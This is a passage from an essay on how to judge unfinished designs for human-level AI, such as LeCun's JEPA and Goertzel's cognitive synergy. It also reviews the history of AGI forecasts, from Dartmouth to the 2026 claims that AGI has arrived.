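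The training method caused this failure, and a known technique fixed it without changing the six modules. This supports the view that a good architecture can survive unexpected problems. But the technique requires recordings that include the robot's actions, and LeCun had asked about learning from video, most of which has no action labels.

LeCun also did not say how the actor should find good actions. He warned that adjusting them gradually might fail when a small change in an action has a sudden effect. H-JEPA's gradual adjustment works for the smooth movements in these tests, but it needs a lot of search. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), the standard planner starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and goes through 30 to 90 rounds of adjustment. WARP-JEPA instead uses a learned method that proposes several plans in one pass and picks the best.

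| What LeCun left open in 2022 | How the JEPA systems of 2026 deal with it |
|---|---|
| Whether a hierarchical JEPA can learn from video | Partly solved, using recordings that include actions |
| How to represent several possible futures without letting the model cheat | H-JEPA avoids the question by making a single prediction for each plan |
| How the actor finds good actions | Several methods work for smooth movements |
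| How to switch between interpretations of an ambiguous scene | Still open |
| How each module works inside | Solved well enough for perception and prediction in these tasks |
| How the short-term memory works | Still open |
| How the configurator divides a task into subgoals | Partly solved when the system receives a picture of the goal |

LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part. In the new systems, a higher-level prediction serves as the subgoal for the level below, which does part of the configurator's job. But a person still has to supply the final goal as a picture. *FF-JEPA* (2026) needs no picture because it learns subgoals from demonstrations, though its results are preliminary and come from the block-pushing task. None of these systems can take an unfamiliar task, work out what counts as success and set up its own perception, world model and costs for it.

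Four years of work have therefore filled some of the gaps around the world model without replacing LeCun's main parts. This is a better result than Goertzel could show for most of CogPrime, partly because other researchers could test a JEPA without building the whole architecture. But the progress has been on the parts LeCun described most fully. If the configurator has only an even chance of working, the complete architecture has at most an even chance too, however good the world models become.

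## What a half-built system can show

Goertzel argued that nobody should expect a partly built mind to do well in tests the way the JEPA systems did. If he is right, a project could go on for decades without an impressive demonstration and still have the correct design.

### Why an unfinished mind might lose every test

Goertzel and Wigmore made the argument in 2011 to explain why researchers could not agree on a test for whether a system was halfway to human-level AI. One proposed test was to send a robot into an ordinary American house to work out how to make coffee. Another was to have a program read a story and answer questions about it. Some researchers thought only a system with most of a mind could pass such tests, while others expected a specialised program to pass them by some trick.

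The argument starts from cognitive synergy. If a human-level AI needs ten components, a system with eight of them would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might do hardly anything. These numbers are only illustrative. Goertzel and Wigmore thought there were probably many routes to general intelligence, but they expected most designs to behave roughly like this.

Synergy alone does not show that an unfinished system will do worse than its rivals, because those might be just as weak. They therefore added a stronger hypothesis, "tricky cognitive synergy", which is that for any given task, some much simpler program does better than six of the ten components working without the other four. This may be because a component that has to work with nine others must be more flexible than one that works alone, so it is harder to build. They had noticed this in their work on OpenCog, where fitting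 a process to the others usually took more effort than preparing a similar one to run by itself.

If this is true, a specialised program will beat an unfinished mind on any test. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers need not worry much about getting impressive results before the system is finished, since "2/3 of an AGI system may not be much use", just as two thirds of a human brain may not be. They said they had not proved this and would celebrate if someone found a good measure of partial progress. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, still called such measures "controversial and problematic", though he thought testing a finished system might be relatively straightforward, for example with the Turing test. Even that was probably too optimistic, because language models have since passed versions of the Turing test, and this has not settled whether they have human-level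 intelligence.

The comparison with the brain doesn't help the argument much. A neuropsychologist who commented on the essay agreed that abilities such as planning depend on several processes working together. But people with damage to one small area often keep most of their other abilities. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still learn to talk and go to school. (Half a brain contains most of the same kinds of part as a whole one, so this isn't quite the case Goertzel and Wigmore had in mind.)

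Language models have also made tricky synergy harder to believe. GPT-4 was well short of human-level AI in 2023, yet OpenAI reported that it beat most earlier systems on a range of standard tests, including systems tuned for a particular test. Goertzel could reply that a language model isn't made of components that need one another, and that his hypothesis still holds for systems that are. But he would then be describing a disadvantage of his own kind of design, not a general fact about intelligence.

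### What the argument costs

Suppose you think a design is as likely to be good as bad. Let $g$ be the chance that a good design produces an impressive partial result, and $b$ the chance that a bad one does. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the design is good becomes

$$\frac{g}{g+b}\text{ after a success, and }\frac{1-g}{(1-g)+(1-b)}\text{ after a failure.}$$

The table assumes that a bad design succeeds 5 per cent of the time.

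| Chance that a good design succeeds | Confidence after one failure | After five independent failures | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 49% | 43% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A critic who expects good designs to show something early is using a figure like the one in the top row. Goertzel and Wigmore in effect use the second row, where failures barely lower confidence, leaving it at 43 per cent even after five. But a success also raises confidence much less. If someone began with only 5 per cent confidence, which is perhaps more realistic for a new design of a mind, a success would raise it to 39 per cent in the top row and only 10 per cent in the second.

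So a designer who uses the argument to excuse a disappointing demonstration can't also treat a good one as strong evidence, unless bad designs almost never produce good demonstrations. If $b$ were 0.1 per cent, a success would raise confidence from even odds to 99 per cent, even with $g$ at 10 per cent. Under tricky synergy, though, simple programs are supposed to pass any test more easily than an unfinished mind. If 30 per cent of bad designs passed because their developers had written them for the test, a success would lower confidence to 25 per cent.

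### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that an early success is progress toward the final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In the 1960s the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, answered that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress toward a flight to the Moon, even though climbing taller trees would barely bring him closer.

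Bar-Hillel's example was machine translation. Programmers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954 and quickly solved many other problems, so researchers believed that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1960 that the many problems already solved were the simplest ones, and that the "few" remaining were very hard. By the time Dreyfus wrote, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on the research, and programs still could not reliably use context to choose the right word. A bigger dictionary doesn't solve this problem, because it lists more meanings of a word like "bank" without helping a program choose between them.

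People can also easily overestimate a result when they don't know what others have done. A geometry program proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal without drawing any extra lines. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised this as a proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that historians attributed the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

But Dreyfus made his own mistake about partial results. He thought the difficulties of the 1960s suggested that digital computers were near their limit and would necessarily have the least success with everyday activities such as using language. He reported in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program from MIT beat him. Anthony Oettinger, who had built that first mechanical dictionary, wrote a friendly preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).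 He noted that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, when it could also be seen as normal in overcoming enormous difficulties.

One success, or one period of slow progress, can't show which of these is right. A series of results is more useful, especially if the tasks get harder while the method stays the same. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had versions of his chess program Belle play one another. Each extra half-move of search made the program stronger, although the gains got smaller. This was fairly good evidence that faster machines would play better chess. Lengthening a translation program's word list provided no such evidence about translation, and the big improvement there eventually came from neural networks.

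### Version I and version II

The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about another way to exaggerate a partial result, which is to describe a program as if it were finished. One section of his paper *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) is headed "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented". According to a blog summary by Paine (2009), McDermott describes a researcher who writes version I of a program, finds out what is wrong with it, and then acts as though version II were already written. This holds back research, presumably because few people want to build something that already seems to exist.

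Praise for an unfinished program can be repeated without its caveats, as happened with a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw. In their 1958 paper, they described the program in detail and called it good in the opening, but warned that it was "not yet fully debugged" and that they could not say much about its behaviour. A year later, at a philosophy conference, Norbert Wiener said that chess machines could give the textbook replies to a master's moves until some point in the middle game. In October 1960, by Dreyfus's account, the program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner.

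McDermott also objected to naming part of a program after what the programmer would like it to do, such as "understand". Thirty-two years later, Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about labelled boxes.

McDermott admitted to making these mistakes himself. He thought most AI workers were responsible people who produced good work in a difficult field, and he was proud of their willingness to explore weird ideas. His complaint is therefore compatible with publishing an unfinished design. LeCun listed what was missing from his design, and Goertzel said his "car-man" example was a thought experiment. The complaint applies to treating a problem as solved once it has been diagnosed, which was a constant temptation throughout the work from Webmind to Hyperon.

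### Twenty questions

When a designer does build version II, other people have to judge whether it corrects a mistake or only explains a failure away. Allen Newell worried about a similar problem in experimental psychology. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1973) lists 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as how quickly people can count a few dots. It also lists 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind searches memory one item at a time or all at once. The individual experiments were excellent, but Newell could not convince himself that another thirty years of them would add up to a science of the mind.

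In one of Newell's examples, people hear two series of items at the same time, one in each ear. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the items in pairs. An early explanation was that switching between ears takes time. Hundreds of papers followed, and in 1972 two psychologists proposed that items simply fade from memory at a steady rate. Newell did not judge whether they were right, but he was confident that they had not settled the matter.

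Newell thought the trouble was that people can do the same task in several ways. Psychologists had theories of memory but not of the control structure, the rules that decide which operation comes next. They could therefore explain almost any result by supposing that people had used a different method. Some drew flow diagrams of the stages, but Newell found these too loose for a machine to do the task by following them.

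The designer of an unfinished AI can blame a failed demonstration on the settings, the way the system divides its attention, or a part that isn't there yet. Any of these explanations may be correct, but if the design allows all of them after every failure, no test can show that it is wrong.

Newell suggested three remedies:

- Build complete models that can actually carry out the experimental task.
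- Choose one complex task, such as chess, and study everything involved in doing it.
- Write a single program that performs many different tasks.

Donald Dansereau's work on mental multiplication came close to the second. He wanted to predict how long people take to work out multiplications such as $17\times 638$ in their heads. His model had at least half a dozen unknown quantities, including the time it takes to move a number into memory. He estimated each one in a separate small experiment, then used them in the model to predict the time for the whole calculation. He could not adjust them afterwards to make the prediction match the results. Developers of an AI could likewise measure two or three finished modules separately and predict how they will perform together.

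Newell spent much of his later career on the third remedy. He developed a general problem-solving architecture called Soar and worked on it until his death in 1992 (Mind Hacks, *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, 2015). Soar could perform many tasks, but it did not lead to human-level AI.

In 1973 he was more cheerful about AI than about psychology, because new AI programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more. Matching the previous version's abilities and adding to them is a useful minimum standard for a revised design. A new version that does one thing better but has lost three other abilities may not be an improvement.

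### Whether a revision predicts anything new

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a stricter standard around 1970. He judged a series of theories together instead of one theory at a time. Scientists may protect a central idea by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true. He called such a series progressive. If the changes only fit known facts, the series is degenerating.

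When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, for example, astronomers could save Newton's theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. This was more than an excuse because Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver solves a problem by reducing the difference between the current state and the goal. Newell and Simon compared the program's steps with the spoken reasoning of a person working on the same logic problem. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program had no way to do. They suggested giving it "a little continuous hindsight about its past actions". Dreyfus compared this to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to save their theory of the planets. By Lakatos's test, the revision would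 have been progressive if a program with hindsight could predict where other people would turn back on new problems.

Goertzel's central idea is cognitive synergy, so replacing PLN or MOSES doesn't count against his theory. But to be progressive, the theory needs new predictions that come true, and it has few. Adding language models to Hyperon looks more like catching up, since nobody had used his theory to predict their success. The addition could still become progressive if he predicted how much better the combined system would do than a language model alone on some class of problems, and tests confirmed the prediction. LeCun has a small success of this kind with H-JEPA. He proposed using more abstract summaries for long-range planning before anyone showed that they helped in the maze.

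Lakatos set no deadline, because he thought a degenerating series could recover. A designer therefore can't use his test to decide when to give up, and anyone paying for the work has to set a deadline separately.

### What a fair record would contain

An unfinished system can perform worse than simpler programs and still provide good evidence, if the designer says beforehand what the theory predicts. In the comments on the 2011 essay, Goertzel accepted that people can measure progress within an approach to the extent that they trust it. He thought the hard part was finding a measure that requires no belief in the approach. But a critic can accept a test within the approach if the design predicts a result that would otherwise be surprising.

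The figures in this table are invented. They compare PLN and MOSES working together with the faster of the two working alone.

| Size of problem | Faster process alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 15 hours | 50 minutes |
| 60, if the trend continues | 46 years | 4 days |

The combination is slower on the smallest problem, but its time grows more slowly with size, as synergy predicts. Each increase of ten in size multiplies its time by 5, compared with 30 for the single process. This result would be much better evidence for the theory than a charming robot. If both times grew by a factor of 30, that would be good evidence against the theory. The last row is a long extrapolation, so the team should test some larger problems before relying on it.

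A fair record of revisions would have an entry for every version. Before each test, the designer would write down his prediction and state which parts were running and which existed only on paper. Afterwards he would record the result, including any failure, along with the cost and the score of a simple rival program. He would then explain what he changed, what the new version should do that the old one could not, and whether it still did everything the old one did. He should also name a result that would make him abandon the central idea. For Webmind, one useful entry would have compared the speed the team expected from the changes it planned in 2001 with the speed Webmind's successor reached.

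### Profiles and blueprints

Goertzel also suggested a test in 2011 that would not depend on anyone's theory. Researchers would give several AI systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks, so that developers could not prepare. He predicted that most general systems would do very badly until they were nearly complete and then improve in one large jump.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, proposes something similar. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. An AI system and a representative sample of adults with at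 least an upper secondary education would do the same private tasks for each faculty. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

Such profiles could help test the synergy hypothesis. If the parts of a mind are useless without one another, a system with a serious weakness in one faculty should do badly on most of the others. If the parts are fairly independent, its scores should vary widely from one faculty to another. Burnell and colleagues describe the abilities of current systems as jagged, which counts against the strict version of the hypothesis. The milder claim, that a system needs all its parts working together to reach human level in every faculty, could still be true.

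Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the tests available for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Their framework also measures what a system can do, not how it does it, so a single low profile can't show whether a design is bad or is good but unfinished. A series of profiles, taken as developers add components, could show whether Goertzel's jump occurs.

In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib try to compare the designs themselves using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the translations between them. They describe an architecture by how its modules may connect, what forms its knowledge may take and what conditions any working version must satisfy. They compare it to a car factory, where workers must fit the axle before the wheels, but either a person or a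 robot can tighten the bolts.

A description like this could make a record of revisions more exact. It would show whether a designer had changed how the components are arranged or only replaced one with another that does the same job, and so whether Hyperon still has the architecture of CogPrime. De los Riscos and colleagues also distinguish what one can prove about an architecture from what a particular system can do and how well it scores in tests. So far they have worked mainly on the architecture, with examples that include reinforcement learning and AIXI. Someone would still have to run PLN and MOSES together to learn whether they make each other faster.

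## The record of claims that human-level AI was near

Most people judging an unfinished design cannot test it themselves, so they look at the field's record instead. Researchers have said since the 1950s that human-level AI was coming soon, and anyone who knows this may give little weight to Goertzel's dates. But the famous forecasts differ considerably in what people predicted and why they were confident. In a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many early forecasts and concluded that some were less extreme than they sound when quoted.

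### The founders

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people study the subject together for two months. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They thought the group could make "a significant advance" on at least one problem, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They did not promise a thinking machine by autumn, though people sometimes read the proposal that way.

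The proposers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop based their confidence on theory. Alan Turing had shown that one general-purpose machine can imitate any other, so if people could describe thinking exactly, a computer could do it. The proposers were probably most wrong about hardware, which they thought was a smaller obstacle than people's inability to write good programs. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas, but he still considered it possible. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung Galaxy S6 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as that computer. In 2006 McCarthy said the workshop had fallen short of his hopes mainly because AI was harder than they had thought.

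In November 1957, Herbert Simon told operations researchers at a banquet in Pittsburgh that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The address appeared the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He and Newell also made four predictions for the next ten years.

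| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that people had posed in the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | From the 1980s, programs imitated famous composers well enough to fool some listeners, but critics disagreed about the music's value |
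| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | This did not happen, though such models became common in some areas |

None of the four predictions is a forecast of human-level AI, and Simon (1998) told a colleague who asked about them that they had nothing to do with the Turing test. According to the extract in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, he based them on recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". So his evidence was working programs and a short trend. One program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a logic textbook. The chess program was much weaker evidence, since it lost to a ten-year-old three years later. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection from someone who had read about that program and laughed at the chess forecast because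 he knew too much about chess.

The same confidence in early programs led Simon to write his best-known sentence, which predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite it from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985, and the forecast was wrong by either date. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage depends on relative cost. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but digs only twice as fast, it may still make sense to have the machine do the accounts and the person dig. Simon could therefore believe that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have jobs, and his words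 seem to mean that.

The mathematician I. J. Good stated his uncertainty more carefully. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. By 1970 his estimate for a machine more intelligent than any person was 1994, give or take ten years. His central date was therefore 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970. He offered both dates as guesses, and supported one with a rough argument from evolution that a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard would be most of the way to a human baby.

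In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He pointed to programs that played games, learned to play them, solved problems in abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language. These programs were real achievements, but each worked only in a small area, and Minsky extrapolated from them to nearly everything people do. A generation later, in the mid-1990s, computers could play excellent chess but could not hold a sensible conversation.

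The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Darrach gave no grounds for the forecast beyond Minsky's "quiet certitude". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and claimed that a robot that could barely get along a straight corridor could travel about the Moon for months. Nobody can now prove what Minsky said, but the source is too unreliable for the forecast to be counted.

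### How typical they were

Muehlhauser concluded that hopes of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some but not all of the field's founders expected it within a couple of decades. He also found that they often failed to convince others. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's general picture of computers was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait.

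Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was doubtful too. He suggested at the same panel that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which only groups of components, not individual ones, had simple, easily described functions. He thought such a machine would be very hard to invent. His description fits modern neural networks fairly well, and people got around the difficulty he foresaw by training the networks instead of working out what each component should do.

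A survey from 1972 gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Donald Michie, who led AI research in Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human level. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50, which meant after 2022. Only a minority expected quick success, but their forecasts are the ones people remember. Muehlhauser also pointed out that most early papers say nothing about timing, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it.

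In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He saw value in industrial automation and in using computers to study the brain, but very little in the work on robots and general intelligence that was supposed to connect them. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion, which made methods that worked on toy problems hopelessly slow on real ones. McCarthy answered that AI had its own subject, the structure of problem solving, separate from both automation and brain research. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and had developed their methods to deal with it. Michie also defended the field in a televised debate.

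Lighthill was right about the programs of his time but, as his critics said, he had not shown any permanent limit. The British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities, then restored funding in the 1980s. Historians often date the first "AI winter" from his report, but Muehlhauser found that they disagree about this, and one describes the years from 1975 to 1985 as boom times.

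### Two large projects of the 1980s

The boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to one narrow job. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three predictions of human-level AI that individuals published from 1971 to 1992, so researchers have not promised it continuously for seventy years. AI researchers had learned some caution, and they introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn one another about expectations.

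In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. Its leaders believed that logic was the right basis for both the software and the hardware, so they set out to build parallel machines that could draw logical conclusions very fast. They built these machines, at a cost of about 54 billion yen. But ordinary computers soon caught up in speed, few people used the new software, and when the project's ten years ended in 1992 the machines could not converse or reason like people. The engineers had largely carried out their design, but fast logical inference was not enough to achieve what they had hoped.

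American companies responded by setting up a research consortium in Texas, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat joined it to start Cyc. Lenat had written EURISKO, a program that designed such odd and effective fleets that he won a national war-game tournament two years running. He concluded from that work that computers that don't know a lot can't learn a lot. This theory gave him confidence in his plan for Cyc, which was to have people write down common sense, one statement at a time, until the system knew enough to learn by itself.

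In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2002, according to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine*, the project had taken 600 person-years and $60 million, and Cyc contained some 1.5 million statements, such as "Every person has a mother." That is about $40 per statement and 2,500 statements per person-year. Lenat still expected that Cyc would "underlie almost all applications that people run on computers". Cyc had half as many statements as the roughly three million items that Cherniak had estimated a whole human mind contains.

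Cyc was nowhere near half a mind. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt had questioned an earlier version in 1994 and found that it knew soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. He thought Lenat should improve Cyc's reasoning instead of adding more facts. Lenat replied that his critics suffered from physics envy, a complaint Yudkowsky also made that year.

Cyc won contracts from companies and the US Defense Department, and by Lenat's death in 2023 it held more than 20 million statements. But it never became the basis of most software, and language models learned a lot of common sense from ordinary text. In *Artificial Dreams*, a critical history of AI with a chapter on Cyc, Ekbia wrote in 2007 that the field had accomplished a lot but had also "failed tremendously, making false promises".

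### Counting the forecasts

Individual stories can't show how reliable forecasts are in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

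The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, so most of the forecasters had to be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 forecasts they counted as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others, so the experts seemed no different from anyone else. The 15 forecasts that had already failed also looked much like the whole set, and Armstrong and Sotala inferred that the newer ones were probably no better.

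Both of those comparisons were faulty. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that someone had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Good and four others appeared in both groups, Goertzel and Hutter counted as non-experts, and the journalist Darrach counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that people could find the mistake because the data were public. Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecaster's field.

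| Forecaster | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build general AI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, though the groups are small. They may know something the others don't. But people who expect success soon are probably also more willing to spend their careers on it, so a designer's optimism is weak evidence for the design.

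AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a subtler mistake in the comparison with failed forecasts. Short-range forecasts fail sooner, so they tend to be overrepresented among the failures so far. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2005, three of the nine forecasts would have failed, two ten-year ones and a twenty-year one. These looked ahead 13 years on average, compared with 20 for all nine, even though forecasters made the same range of predictions each time. So if failed forecasts resemble the whole set, the later forecasters have probably behaved differently from the earlier ones.

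AI Impacts also found that forecasts from before and after 2000 looked similar, but that all six from before 1980 were shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the original 95 entries became 65 after duplicates and other doubtful entries were removed and a few missing ones added. It also reports that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, presumably because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them.

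None of these corrections shows that the forecasts were good. Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect poor forecasts, and it still stands. Experts judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that experience with human-level AI. People can estimate how long familiar hard work will take, but they can hardly ever estimate when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala therefore thought people should accept a forecast that assumes only hard work is needed only if the forecaster makes a good case that nothing else is missing. A designer who says that only engineering remains has to make the same case.

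### Sceptics who were wrong

Pessimists about AI have also made mistaken claims. Dreyfus's claims about the limits of digital computers have held up poorly, although Muehlhauser found his criticism of the methods of the 1960s largely correct. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, also a sceptic, guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Many early AI researchers had believed something similar, and so expected progress in chess to bring them close to human-level AI. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, showed that this shared assumption was false.

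After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. It took 19 years. Hut based his estimate on the size of the game and the weakness of existing programs, and he could not have known how well learning by self-play would work.

More recent forecasts were wrong in both directions. In 2016 researchers surveyed AI experts about when machines would reach particular milestones. According to the table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the experts expected that in 2026 AI would first be able to write simple Python code and give good answers to open-ended factual questions, but it reached these milestones in 2021 and 2022 respectively. They also expected a machine to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as any person by about 2021, but neither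 had happened when the table was published. Levermore (2023) also concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An expert who underestimates test scores can still be right about when machines will do the full range of intellectual work, because the tests cover only part of it. But people who forecast cautiously to avoid the founders' mistake have now made errors too.

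### "AGI has arrived"

In September 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that the chip company's chief executive made the same claim that month.

Both men had an interest in making the claim. Huang also wrote in his post that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were to come. The post was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He had also recently called the term AGI effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. This is a reason to examine the system instead of relying on the speakers,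 though it doesn't make the claim false.

The AGI Society, which runs the main conference on general AI, did so within days. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man had named a definition or a test, and compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. No test is generally accepted. The proposals range from Turing's imitation game to making coffee in an unfamiliar house, and nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities they require.

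Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle worlds with no instructions, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It scored much lower on some tests of practical computer work, including 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, though this score is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled people would do.

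ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra with two versions of the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard version, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Much of the result therefore depended on the design of the software around the model. ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, and cautioned that even a nearly perfect score on its test does not prove that a model is AGI.

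According to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected that such a large conclusion requires a clear definition and convincing evidence. He referred to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had already proposed, with success on at least eight counting as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing long programs without bugs, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. This standard is demanding, since few people could do the last of these, but Marcus had published it beforehand, while Huang and Brockman offered no standard.

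OpenAI had also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a different, stronger model produced it and that Astra only formalised and checked it, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI can do with several systems than of what Astra can do.

The claims of 2026 differ from those of 1957 and 1967 because they concern a system that exists. People can test it, and much of the disagreement is now about what counts as human-level AI. If the term means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, the published results are strong evidence for parts of that range and leave other parts untested. Even if Huang is right, Astra belongs to a family of systems developed through training and testing, so it would not vindicate any of the paper designs that people have called nearly complete.

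### What a run of failures can show

A base rate is the share of similar past claims that came true. It gives a sensible starting point when someone makes a new claim and you know little else about it. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success next time, after $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

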